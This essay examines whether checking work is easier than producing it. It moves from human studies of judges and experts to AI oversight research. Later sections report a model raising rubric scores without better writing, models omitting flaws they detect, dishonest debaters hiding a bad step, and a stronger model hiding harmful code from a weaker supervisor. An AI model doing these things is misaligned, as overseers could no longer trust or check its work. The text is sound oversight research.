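None of this shows that good judges are good makers, because the study didn't measure how accurately anyone judged. It found that evaluators benefited most from ideas on unfamiliar topics and tended to propose a new solution to the problem they had just read about. An employee could learn about a problem this way even if she approved a bad solution to it.

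### Circus performers and their managers

Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, measured how accurately 339 circus professionals predicted the public's reactions to new acts. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who’s the Better Judge of a Good Idea*, 177 of them created acts, 120 were managers, and 42 did both. Each watched ten videos and predicted how many people would like each act, share the video, or go to see the act. Berg then showed 13,248 members of the public one video each. They rated it and could share it or give the performers part of a small cash bonus.

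Circus creators predicted the success of other people's acts more accurately than circus managers did, and people who did both jobs came in between. Managers were no better overall than 150 people from outside the circus, and INSEAD Knowledge's *Forecasting the Success of Innovations* reports that they did worse on one measure. Managers tended to underrate unusual acts, some of which were among the most popular.

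According to Lee (2016), most of the managers had once been creators, so they had presumably known much of what the creators knew. They may have lost their good judgment after promotion, or the circuses may have promoted people who never had it. Berg favours the first explanation. He thinks creators get used to searching for new ways an act might succeed, while managers compare the act with what succeeded before.

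In a laboratory experiment, people assigned at random to one of two groups either thought up new products or described criteria for judging them. Everyone then ranked four other product ideas. Those who had thought up products were more likely to rank first the idea that consumers liked best.

This shows that briefly generating ideas can change how people judge, but not that it makes them better judges in general. The best of the four products was also highly novel, so anything that made people favor novelty more would have improved their scores. If consumers had preferred a conventional product, the same change might have lowered their scores.

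Creators lost their advantage when they judged their own acts, which they overrated. This is compatible with Guo and colleagues' finding that skill at generating ideas and skill at judging them go together more closely when people rate their own ideas, because a juggler can rank her own acts correctly and still overestimate how well each will do. Berg also found that creators' advantage shrank if their own poor ideas had succeeded anyway, perhaps because they had learned the wrong lesson from undeserved success.

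### Marking other people's grammar

Justin Kruger and David Dunning argued in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999) that people who lack a skill often don't realise it, because recognising a right answer takes the same knowledge as producing one. They tested students on humour, grammar and logic. On average, students in the bottom quarter did better than only 12% of participants but thought they had done better than 62%.

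Critics point out that this pattern can appear even if bad students are no worse than good ones at judging themselves. Suppose nobody has any idea how they did, and everyone guesses that they beat 60% of the others. The bottom quarter, who on average beat 12.5%, overestimate themselves by 47.5 points. The top quarter, who on average beat 87.5%, underestimate themselves by 27.5 points. The worst students would then look the worst at judging themselves, even though the best students knew just as little about how they did.

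Luck has a similar effect. A student who normally does well but has a bad day will look overconfident if she reports her usual level. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) analyzed the intelligence scores of 929 people using methods meant to avoid these problems. They found little sign that people with low scores were worse at estimating their own intelligence.

A less famous part of the 1999 study holds up better. Kruger and Dunning brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter of the grammar test and 19 from the top, and asked each to mark five other students' tests. On average, the bottom group's marks correlated with the true scores at 0.37, and the top group's at 0.66. The statistical objection doesn't apply here, because these students were judging other people's tests. If luck had put some of them in the wrong group, that would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

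Thirty-six students is a small sample, but a larger study supports the same conclusion. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) tested thousands of people on grammar and logic. The model that best fit their results assumes that poor performers are worse at telling which of their answers are right.

The finding that people who know less grammar are worse at judging it still holds. This is unsurprising, since marking a sentence and writing it correctly use the same rules. But it doesn't imply the same for tasks where checking uses different knowledge. For example, someone who has never solved a hard sudoku can still check a completed one perfectly.

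### A sociologist among physicists

Some people seem able to judge a field without having worked in it. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish *contributory expertise*, the ability to do a field's work, from *interactional expertise*, the ability to discuss that work fluently with the people who do it. They argue that people acquire interactional expertise by talking with experts over a long time, and that peer reviewers often rely on it when they read work outside their own speciality.

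Collins is an example himself. He spent more than 30 years talking to physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space and time, but he didn't do the physics himself. In a test published in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven questions about the field. Nine researchers read both sets of answers without knowing who had written which. Seven couldn't tell who the physicist was, and the other two chose Collins.

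Collins, Evans and their colleagues ran similar *imitation games* on everyday abilities. A judge who has the ability puts written questions to two hidden people, one who has it and one who is pretending. Colour-blind people could usually pass as having normal colour vision, presumably because they grew up around people who constantly talk about colour. People with normal vision were much worse at pretending to be colour-blind, and people without perfect pitch couldn't convince judges who had it. Few people have spent much time hearing others discuss colour-blindness or perfect pitch.

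These results count against the idea that only makers can understand a field, but passing as an expert is easier than judging well. A colour-blind man can explain convincingly why a red tie clashes with a pink shirt, but he may still wear them together. Similarly, Collins showed that he could answer questions as a physicist would, but he did not show that he could predict which detector design would work. He skipped the laboratory work, but his understanding took three decades of conversation, longer than most physicists take to train.

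### Choosing between two experts

Most people who need an expert have neither kind of expertise. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers a novice who has to choose between two apparent experts who disagree. The novice can't settle the question himself, but he may be able to find out which expert is more reliable. Goldman compares him with a juror who didn't see a crime but can ask whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

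Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence that a novice could use. Levy (2024) replies in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that when a dispute persists, using any of them well takes expertise the novice lacks.

| Evidence for trusting an expert | Levy's objection |
|---|---|
| She answers her opponent's arguments better | A practised debater can sound convincing and be wrong |
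| Other experts agree with her | They may only be copying one another |
| People who can assess experts rate her highly, or she has good credentials | The novice has to decide which assessors to trust, and both sides often have good credentials |
| She has no interest in misleading him | Each side accuses the other of bias |
| Her past predictions came true | The two sides may dispute what counts as success |

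Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reach their answers independently. Suppose an expert is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. If three such experts independently reach the same answer, it is about 98% likely to be right. If two of them just repeat the first, it is still only 80% likely. A novice sees three experts agreeing in both cases. Levy points out that scientists have to rely on one another to some extent, and that only someone who knows the field can say how much is too much.

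Track records can also mislead. Levy says that a driver whose new brake pads work has good evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but still doesn't know whether the old ones needed replacing. *Expertise and public policy*, the Parliament of Australia's guide for politicians, recommends questions much like Goldman's, including which expert seems more credible and which side more experts support, but concedes that all of these strategies have problems.

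Levy thinks people use the criteria to extend trust from sources they already trust to new ones, which works well if the original sources are good and badly otherwise. He grants that choosing between two experts' answers may take less expertise than answering the question from scratch, because a novice can build on whatever the experts agree about.

His pessimism seems right for long-running public disputes, but these are an unusual sample. As he says, when a track record is easy to read, people have usually used it already to settle the argument. Someone who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still look up on the predicted day, and so can choose between astronomers and astrologers on that question without a philosopher's help. Wentworth complains that people mostly notice the tasks they can check, whereas philosophers who study the choice between experts mostly notice the choices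 that novices can't make.

### The Expert and the Charlatan

Alysandratos, Boukouras and colleagues, in *The Expert and the Charlatan*, tested how people choose between experts when they see only the experts' answers. British participants answered 11 multiple-choice questions about economics, chosen because at least 70% of a sample of academic economists agreed on the answer. After each question, participants saw the answers of two computerised advisers. In most sessions, one adviser, the "Expert", was right 85% of the time. The other, the "Charlatan", always gave the answer that laypeople had most often given in an earlier survey, which was right for only six of the 11 questions. Participants then picked one adviser to answer all the questions for them, and earned money for each correct answer.

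Participants overwhelmingly picked the Charlatan. In some sessions, the experimenters explained beforehand exactly how the Charlatan chose its answers, but this hardly helped. When participants could see the correct answer after each question and switch advisers, their choices improved only slowly and partially.

Participants seem to have picked the adviser who agreed with them, which works only for people who are usually right. The average participant answered about 47% of the questions correctly. She could expect to agree with the Charlatan 63% of the time, because that was the average popularity of its answers in the survey. She would agree with the Expert when both were right, or when both were wrong in the same way. With three wrong answers to choose from, the chance is

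0.47 × 0.85 + 0.53 × 0.15 / 3 ≈ 0.43

Over 11 questions, that is about seven matches with the Charlatan and five with the Expert. A participant who knew how the advisers worked should have picked the one who agreed with her less. The adviser who agreed with her more would be more likely to be the Expert only if she got more than about 73% of the questions right. Like the students who marked grammar tests badly, most participants judged the advisers against their own wrong answers.

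The choice in the experiment was harder than many real ones, because participants couldn't see the advisers' credentials or hear their reasons. Economics may also be an unusually bad subject for novices, since popular beliefs about it are often wrong. But participants who knew that the Charlatan always gave the popular answer could find the Expert without knowing any economics. They only had to recognise that they were laypeople, so the Charlatan would tend to agree with them.

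## Ways to make checking cheaper

Most ways of making checking easier move the work to an earlier time or to another person, and they usually leave something unchecked. For example, anyone with a list of the correct answers could have marked the Expert and the Charlatan, but somebody who knew economics would have had to write the list first.

### Tests written in advance

Wei points out that preparation can make answers much easier to check. One of his examples is Leetcode, a website where programmers practise coding problems. The site runs each submitted program against tests written in advance, so nobody has to read the code.

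Suppose a teacher needs two hours to read and check one student's program. She could instead spend 40 hours writing a *test suite*, a collection of inputs with their correct outputs, and then check each program in six minutes. That saves her 1.9 hours per program, so writing the suite saves time overall if she has at least 22 programs to check (40 / 1.9 ≈ 21.05).

| Programs to check | Hours if she reads them all | Hours if she writes tests |
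|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 41 |
| 21 | 42 | 42.1 |
| 22 | 44 | 42.2 |
| 200 | 400 | 60 |

If she changes the assignment next year and spends 20 hours revising the tests, she needs another 11 programs to recover that time.

The suite checks only the inputs she thought of. Suppose the task is to find the largest number in a list, and every list in her tests contains at least one positive number. A program that starts with 0 as the largest number so far will pass every test, but it will answer 0 for a list containing only −3 and −5. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Jiawei Liu and colleagues (2023) expanded the tests for a popular set of programming problems about 80-fold. For some language models, the measured success rate fell by more than a quarter, because wrong programs had passed the old tests.

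A mistake in the suite also affects every submission. A tired teacher grading by hand may misjudge one program, but if she writes a wrong expected output into the suite, it will reject every correct program.

Preparation helps only partly with another of Wei's tasks, "Name a Dutch soccer player". A checker with a list of famous players can quickly accept most correct answers, but can't reject a name just because it isn't on the list, since it may belong to someone who played for a small club in 1962.

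### Reasons and proofs from the producer

A maker can save the judge time by explaining why her work should succeed, but the explanation can also persuade the judge to accept bad work. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues gave people an AI system's answers to three kinds of question, sometimes with explanations. The explanations made people more likely to accept an answer whether or not it was right.

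A *proof assistant*, such as Lean, reduces this danger by accepting a step only if it follows from fixed rules. Here is a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. A number is even if it is 2 times a whole number.
2. Call the two even numbers 2*m* and 2*n*, where *m* and *n* are whole numbers.
3. Their sum is 2*m* + 2*n*, which equals 2(*m* + *n*).
4. Since *m* + *n* is a whole number, the sum is even.

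A mathematician types something close to this, and parts of Lean fill in details such as the rule that allows her to take out the 2. A small core program called the *kernel* then checks every step of the completed proof. If Lean fills in a detail wrongly, the kernel should reject the proof, so a sceptic can concentrate on whether the kernel works.

As with OpenAI's manuscripts, somebody still has to check that the theorem is the one people wanted. Suppose a company orders a program that sorts lists, and the contractor proves that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, because an empty list is in order. The company also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

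Definitions can mislead a reader too. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), because the natural numbers don't include −2. Someone who reads the minus sign in the usual way may misunderstand what a theorem claims. A theorem may also rest on assumptions that can't all be true. For example, one can prove anything about even primes greater than 2, since there are none.

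The producer does most of the work in this method. For the seL4 microkernel, the proof took at least five times as much work as the code. The judge still has to read the statement and its definitions. These may fill one page when the proof fills 1,000, but understanding that page can require an expert.

### Accepting only what is easy to check

Many websites accept comments written in Markdown, a simple notation, instead of raw HTML. Each site's own program converts the comments into HTML, and checking that one program carefully takes less work than checking the code in every comment.

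Websites that accept comments in Markdown still have to check them. Standard Markdown lets writers include raw HTML, and a link can contain a command for the reader's browser to run, so careful sites block both. This also prevents writers from using harmless HTML features, such as coloured text. It doesn't show whether a comment is true or whether a link leads to a fraudster's shop.

Programming languages can impose similar limits. In C, a program can keep using memory after releasing it, which may let an attacker take control of the computer. In Rust, a newer language, each piece of memory has one owner at a time, and the compiler rejects any program that might break the rules about which parts of a program can use it. Like the crude checker that rejects every loop, it also rejects some safe programs.

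These rules seem to save reviewers time. In November 2025, Google reported that changes to its Android system written in Rust spent about 25% less time in code review than changes in C++, and that developers reversed them about a quarter as often. Google didn't assign the languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the programmers or the kind of code they wrote. Rust also lets programmers mark sections as "unsafe", where they can do things the compiler can't check. Its rules also don't prevent logic errors, such as charging a customer twice.

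### Critics who name a flaw

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to point out flaws in summaries. There were three kinds of summary: some written by other models, some written by people, and some written by people to be deliberately misleading. For all three kinds, the criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

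In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike, who worked on the study, puts the gain at 50% more flaws found. The size of the gain surprised him, because the model was no better than people at the task, which people don't find hard. He suggests that the people may not have been very careful, or that even weak models are good at noticing random flaws. The figure doesn't show how many flaws remained. If there were ten flaws, someone who found six instead of four would have found 50% more but still missed four.

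A model may also detect flaws that it doesn't point out. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell good answers from bad ones with how well they could explain what was wrong, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their criticisms. Leike says the gap between the two abilities was surprisingly small, but worries that it didn't shrink as models grew. A judge could therefore ask the critic for a score as well as a list of flaws. If the score is low and every listed flaw is trivial, she should keep looking for others.

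Critics also raise false alarms, which the judge must spend time checking. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a free program for transferring data that billions of devices use. In *Death by a thousand slops* (July 2025), he wrote that only about 5% of the security holes reported to the project that year were genuine. He thought AI had written about a fifth of the reports. Three or four people spent perhaps half an hour each on every report, and sometimes much longer. Even at three people and half an hour each, that is 1.5 hours of work per report, or 30 hours per genuine hole. The project stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026.

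AI was only part of the problem. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to look for faults in curl and sent the project a long list, which led to around 50 fixes. He knew enough to choose good tools and remove many of the false alarms, which saved Stenberg's team work.

Christiano points out that people can easily confirm a real security hole, but the judge also has to dismiss claims that are wrong. A project can reduce this work by accepting only reports that include an input that makes the program fail, so the judge can run it and see what happens. But Leike notes that showing some bugs takes a complicated test case, and the judge may then need another assistant to look for mistakes in the test.

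### Critics who argue with each other

In *debate*, two critics argue for opposite answers, and each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. An audience member at Leike's talk said he often listens to physicists talk about quantum gravity, which he doesn't really understand, and has learned to get two of them to argue.

Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate with questions about stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Two language models that had read the story defended different answers, using quotations that a program confirmed were in the text. Human judges who hadn't read the story chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had no help.

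Debate could help these judges a lot because the debaters were quoting from a text the judges couldn't see. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weaker language models to judge stronger ones. Debate again helped when the judge lacked the text. When the debaters had no extra information, as with mathematics questions, the results were mixed, and the judge sometimes did as well answering alone.

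Later results are mixed too. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) report in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that people judged claims about Covid-19 more accurately after a debate between two AI advisers than after hearing from one. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), is less encouraging. They used games between language models to estimate how often a weak model could successfully supervise a much stronger one with help from models of intermediate strength. The gap was 400 points on a scale like the one for chess ratings, where a player 400 points ahead should score about ten points in 11 games. The estimated success rate was about 52% in debate, but only 10% when the task was to catch harmful code that the stronger model had hidden.

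Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a deeper problem in 2020, which they call *obfuscated arguments*. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false claim with a 100-step argument that has one wrong step. Her opponent knows the claim is false, but nobody knows which step is wrong. A judge who examines one step at random has a 1% chance of finding it. He can't reject every 100-step argument in which nobody can find a flaw, because he would also reject sound ones. The interactive proof that counts guest lists avoids this problem because random questions will almost certainly expose a false claim, but ordinary arguments don't have that property.

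### Imagining that the project has failed

A team can also act as its own critic. In a *premortem*, the members imagine that their plan has already failed and explain why. Collins, in *The premortem*, sets out the usual procedure:

1. The leader explains the plan.
2. She announces that it has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person writes down every reason they can think of, including those they would normally be too polite to mention.
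4. They take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager, until they have recorded them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

The psychologist Gary Klein (2003), in *The Pre‐Mortem*, allows about an hour for a pre-mortem, so a team of eight takes eight person-hours. In one of his cases, a team was developing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. A member who had said nothing until then pointed out that the software would run too slowly on laptops in the field. Other developers already knew of a shortcut that would fix this but had been reluctant to mention it. Here the exercise helped by getting people to share what they already knew.

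The usual evidence for the method is a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. In *Performing a Project Premortem*, Klein describes this as a 30% improvement in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons. But extra reasons are only useful if they are good, and Collins points out that the researchers didn't assess their quality.

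Several later tests measured people's confidence in a plan. In 2010, Veinott and colleagues asked 178 students to assess a plan for a lockdown during a swine flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed lowered their confidence about twice as much as listing its drawbacks, or its pros and cons. *Premortem* (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020) reports that, in an experiment with 53 students, imagining failure also lowered confidence more than imagining success did. Lowering confidence is useful if people begin too confident, as they often do, but these tests don't show whether the method makes people doubt good plans as well as bad ones.

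A 2016 experiment, which Collins also describes, is better evidence. In it, 101 experienced managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a torpedo with a new type of fuse. Some teams did a premortem and the others brainstormed. Judges who didn't know which method a team had used rated the risks. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and were more likely to foresee unexpected problems that had arisen in the real project the exercise was based on. That makes only 17 to 25 teams, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. *How to Catch a Black Swan*, a dissertation on the same subject, explains that finding such risks matters because a team unknowingly accepts any risk it hasn't identified.

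People don't always act on what they find. Gandhi (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, reports three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failure became less confident, but did no more than other participants to improve their results. They also tended to blame things they couldn't control, such as luck or the weather. People who imagined success mentioned outside causes less often, even though luck matters as much to winning a bet on basketball as to losing one. These participants were thinking about their own predictions and goals. A team may do better, because its members can point out one another's mistakes.

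A premortem can also do harm. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used the method in government, warn that the results may leak to the press, and that participants may use the exercise to delay a plan or water it down until it has little risk but also little benefit. They therefore ran their premortems quietly, in a trusted group and without a written record. This prevents some leaks, but without a record it is hard to find out later which warnings were right.

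### When the critic finds nothing

In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested how much such reviews miss. They ran two workshops at a London service that monitors patients taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. In each, three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer used the same diagram of the clinic's work to look for things that could go wrong. The workshops used different methods, but neither was a premortem. Participants found 61 risks in one workshop, which took two hours, and 72 in the other, which took six.

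Fewer than half of the risks on either workshop's list were also on the other's. The longer workshop gave 12 risks its highest rating, and seven of those had no match in the shorter one. The lists differed this much even though the same people led both workshops and might have carried ideas from one to the other.

The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many risks both groups missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them, and seeing what share of a second catch has marks. If partial matches count as half, the two lists shared about 23 risks, so the first group found about 32% of the second group's 72. If it found the same share of all risks, its 61 risks were 32% of about 190, which is also the total Potts and colleagues calculate. Together the two groups found about 110, so they missed about 80. The true number is probably higher,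 because some risks are easy for everyone to spot, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate.

Both groups missed problems other people at the service already knew about. Earlier investigations had identified poor communication with family doctors as a major danger, but it barely came up in either workshop because the diagram showed only work the service controlled. Nobody mentioned hygiene or needle injuries either, although the clinic took blood samples. One group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list.

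So a critic who finds nothing may provide little reassurance. Suppose a plan has a 50% chance of containing one fatal flaw, and a review with a 32% chance of finding such a flaw finds none. The chance that the flaw is there falls only to

(0.5 × 0.68) / (0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5) ≈ 40%

If the review had a 90% chance of finding it, the figure would fall to 9%.

Leike suggests measuring this by planting flaws. A tester makes a flawed copy of each real answer, then shows reviewers either the original or the copy, chosen at random. She compares the results of reviewers who have a critic with those of reviewers who don't. This takes the tester time, and the results may not apply to real flaws. Leike concedes that the flaws people plant may be easy to find, and a member of his audience pointed out that a reviewer might notice signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. The tester can also plant only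 the kinds of flaw she thinks of. If someone from either workshop had planted flaws in the clinic's procedures, she might still not have thought of needles.

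## Language models, and the dispute over delegating research to them

Nobody knew exactly how many risks the clinic's reviewers had missed, because nobody had a complete list. Language models are easier to test, because researchers can ask one model to answer thousands of questions and to check thousands of answers, then compare how well it does each. The comparison matters to anyone who wants to hand research to AI systems, because a person or another AI system will have to check the work.

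### What a model gains by filtering its own answers

In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Song, Zhang and colleagues define the *generation-verification gap* as the improvement a model makes by filtering its own answers. The model answers each question many times and scores each answer. The researchers then give high-scoring answers more weight and measure how much better the weighted answers are than the originals.

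Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly, and then accepts 80% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 32 right ones and 12 wrong ones, so about 73% of the accepted answers are right. The gap between that and the original 40% is about 33 percentage points. The gap is zero for a model that accepts every answer or accepts answers at random.

This measures how much checking helps, which depends on the answers as well as the checker. A perfect checker raises accuracy by only one percentage point if 99% of the answers are already right, and it adds nothing if the model never produces a right answer.

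Other researchers use the same name for a simpler measure, a model's score at checking answers minus its score at producing them. The two measures can disagree completely. If a model can never name the capital of Mongolia but always recognises it, the first measure shows no gap on that question and the second shows the largest possible gap.

### Marking its own proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared how well models write mathematical proofs with how well they check them. They asked GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to solve 80 recent problems, from contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad, step by step. Human experts marked 1,860 steps in 200 solutions, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a proper justification. They found that 58% of the steps were right, but a much smaller share of whole solutions was.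 Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no errors.

The marking took more than 500 hours, including three rounds of review, which is at least two and a half hours per solution. Gemini took up to 15 minutes to write each one, so careful human checking took at least ten times as long as writing.

Each model also graded its own solutions. Pandit and colleagues found that, for nearly every problem, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had got right. They conclude that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

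That conclusion is too strong, because a model that approved every step it wrote would score the same on checking as on writing, since it would judge only the right steps correctly. A model therefore scores higher on checking whenever it rejects more wrong steps than right ones. Suppose a model writes a ten-step proof in which six steps are right, then rejects one of the four wrong steps and approves the rest. It has judged seven steps correctly after writing only six correctly, but it has still approved three wrong steps.

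Some models' approval was much more reliable than others'. Claude Sonnet 4 marked all 200 solutions, and its scores imply that it passed about 97% of the right steps but caught only about 44% of the wrong ones. Llama 3.3, an older model, caught about 10% of the wrong steps. GPT-5 did best, with an average of 87% across right and wrong steps. The weaker models failed mainly by passing nearly everything, and the models' ranking as checkers roughly matched their ranking at solving hard problems.

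Stronger models also made mistakes that were harder to find. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude all caught errors most easily in solutions by Claude, the weakest of the three. This is a problem for supervising a strong model with a weaker one.

The small model gpt-oss-20B checked steps better when it could reason for longer. Its score, which penalises poor performance on either correct or incorrect steps, rose from 60 to 71. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 of its quick judgments hardly helped, probably because they missed many of the same errors.

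Having the right answer helps much more. Chandak and colleagues asked DeepSeek V3, a large model, to mark a smaller model's answers to hard mathematics questions. On a scale where 0 means agreeing with the true marks no more than chance would and 1 means agreeing perfectly, it scored 0.72 when it had to work out for itself whether an answer was right, and 0.98 when it had the correct answer. A model about a four-hundredth of its size scored 0.97 with the correct answer. A report that a model is good at marking therefore means little unless we know whether the model had the answers.

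### Facts a model can recognise but not recall

A model may also recognise a fact that it can't produce. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) studied this in *The Future of Facts*. They invented 150 facts, such as that a drug called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models on ten differently worded statements of each. At intervals they asked each model to name the cure, to confirm the right one, and to reject a wrong one.

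All the models learned to recognise facts before they could recall them. A model that had seen too little could do neither. After more training, it could say whether Hoibalbali was the cure, but couldn't name the cure when asked. Most models learned to do both with further training.

Davidson and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which they asked about events between 2002 and 2024. The models could both recognise and recall recent values of a widely reported stock index. They reached that stage later for basketball scores and never reached it for winning lottery numbers, which few people write about.

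Part of the gap comes from the form of the question. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but almost never when the answer is the name of a drug. Davidson and colleagues allow for this, and point out that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Models can also detect wrong answers that look sensible to people. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model on the answer options from a multiple-choice test without showing it the questions, and it picked the right option out of ten 41% of the time.

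Models can also be less reliable at checking answers than at generating them. Davidson and colleagues changed some of their invented facts and trained the models on the new versions. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to check answers, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. Such a model would give a user the current treatment for a disease and then approve a leaflet recommending the old one.

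### Choosing among its own stories

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) tested for a generation-verification gap in story writing, which has no answer key. They had a model write several stories from the same prompt, compare every pair, and choose the story that won most often. They defined a model as having a gap if, for some number of stories, the one it chose was better on average than a single attempt. GPT-5.2 judged which stories were better. Two small models had a gap with as few as two stories. The benefit of choosing grew with the number of stories and was greater for the larger model.

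The test is easy to pass, though, because any judge with a predictive validity above zero gains something by choosing the highest-rated option, according to the formula for the baker who picks the best of many recipes. A model whose ratings had a correlation of only 0.05 with quality would pass if it rated enough stories. So the test shows that the models judge stories better than chance, but not that judging is easier than writing. Judging also takes a lot of computation, since choosing among ten stories requires 45 comparisons.

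In the same paper, Motwani and colleagues first trained a model to write stories that scored well against a fixed list of criteria. The scores climbed steadily, but after a few hundred rounds of training the model was raising them without writing better stories, by GPT-5.2's standard.

The researchers then had the judge, which was the original untrained model, compare stories with each other instead of scoring them separately, and they introduced the criteria one at a time. Each new criterion counted for half the total when it was added, so the basis for scoring kept changing. By about 1,300 rounds, GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's about 75% of the time, and human readers preferred them 70.5% of the time. A small model's own judgment was good enough to improve its writing, as long as it couldn't exploit the same criteria for too long.

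### Models that write better also judge better

Among people, the correlation between skill at producing ideas and skill at judging them was only 0.13 in the studies that Guo and colleagues combined. Among language models it's much higher. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) ranked 15 models by how well they answered users' requests, and again by how well they judged other models' answers. The two rankings correlated at 0.84 on one set of requests and 0.97 on a harder, more technical set.

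Several features of the study raise these figures. Both rankings were based on GPT-4o's judgments, so a model with similar preferences would tend to do well in both. Liu and colleagues also discarded more than half of the pairs of answers because GPT-4o's choice of the better answer changed when they swapped the order. With those pairs included, the correlation dropped significantly. The models also ranged in size, and larger models would tend to do better in both rankings.

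Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show which task is easier. If every model were twice as good at writing as at judging, the rankings would still match exactly. But the result suggests that a company shouldn't expect a model that writes poorly to judge well, which agrees with what Pandit and colleagues found about proofs.

### Verifier's law

AI companies often train models by trial and error. A model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls this *verifier's law* and predicts that AI will solve every task that is possible to solve and easy to check.

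He lists five conditions that make training easier:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes seconds.
3. A computer can check many solutions at once.
4. The score closely tracks how good the solution is.
5. Solutions can be ranked, not just passed or failed.

One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 smaller hexagons of equal size. A program can measure any proposed arrangement, and a slight improvement gets a slightly better score. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that repeatedly proposes solutions and tests them, works on problems of this kind. Factoring RSA-250 also meets the first four conditions, but a nearly correct pair of factors gets no credit, so a system that learned only from its score would have nothing to guide it.

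The experiments on stories fit the fourth condition well, since training stalled once the score no longer tracked quality. They fit the first condition less well, because the stories improved although readers disagree about what makes a story good. Proofs are harder to reconcile with the law. Human experts needed hours to mark each one, yet Pandit and colleagues note that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Skill learned on problems with simple numerical answers may carry over to proofs, or AI graders may have replaced the experts. Either way, AI systems did well at a task that takes people hours to check.

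The law is also hard to refute as Wei states it. If AI fails at an easily checked task, such as predicting next week's lottery numbers, he can say the task was impossible. The law is still a good guide to where training will go quickly, but someone who wants AI to do research also needs to know what to do when the work is hard to check.

### Leike's plan for alignment research

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike argues that researchers only have to build an AI system that can do alignment research, and then spend their time evaluating what it produces, rather than solve the whole problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The results would help them make the next system safer, and that system could do better research.

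Such a system could be easier to control than a general-purpose one. It wouldn't need an internet connection, a memory that lasts between tasks, or much knowledge of biology. It wouldn't have to pursue goals over long periods, and it could be slow or expensive, because it wouldn't compete with other products. Leike also thinks people could use it without fully trusting it, because they would discard anything they couldn't rigorously evaluate.

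If people check everything, the ratio of research time to checking time limits how much they gain. Suppose checking a piece of research takes a tenth as long as doing it. Ten researchers who only checked could then keep up with the output of 100 researchers, however fast the AI system worked. Leike's estimate of the ratio for conference papers, over 80, would allow far more, but those reviews were too unreliable for anyone who needs to avoid false passes.

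Leike supports the general principle with examples from daily life. Spectators can tell who is winning a game that they couldn't play well themselves. Employers spend much less time assessing their staff than the staff spend working, and he argues that if these assessments didn't work, promotions and dismissals would be more or less random. In both cases, though, the judge can also use results, such as the score of a match or, eventually, a salesman's sales.

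He also gives nutritional supplements as an example where judging goes badly. Few buyers have the laboratory equipment to test what is in them, and many supplements don't contain what is on the label or don't have the advertised effects. Alignment research could resemble either case. An experiment that makes today's models more honest gives results straight away, but a plan for controlling a much more capable system may not visibly fail until somebody has built that system.

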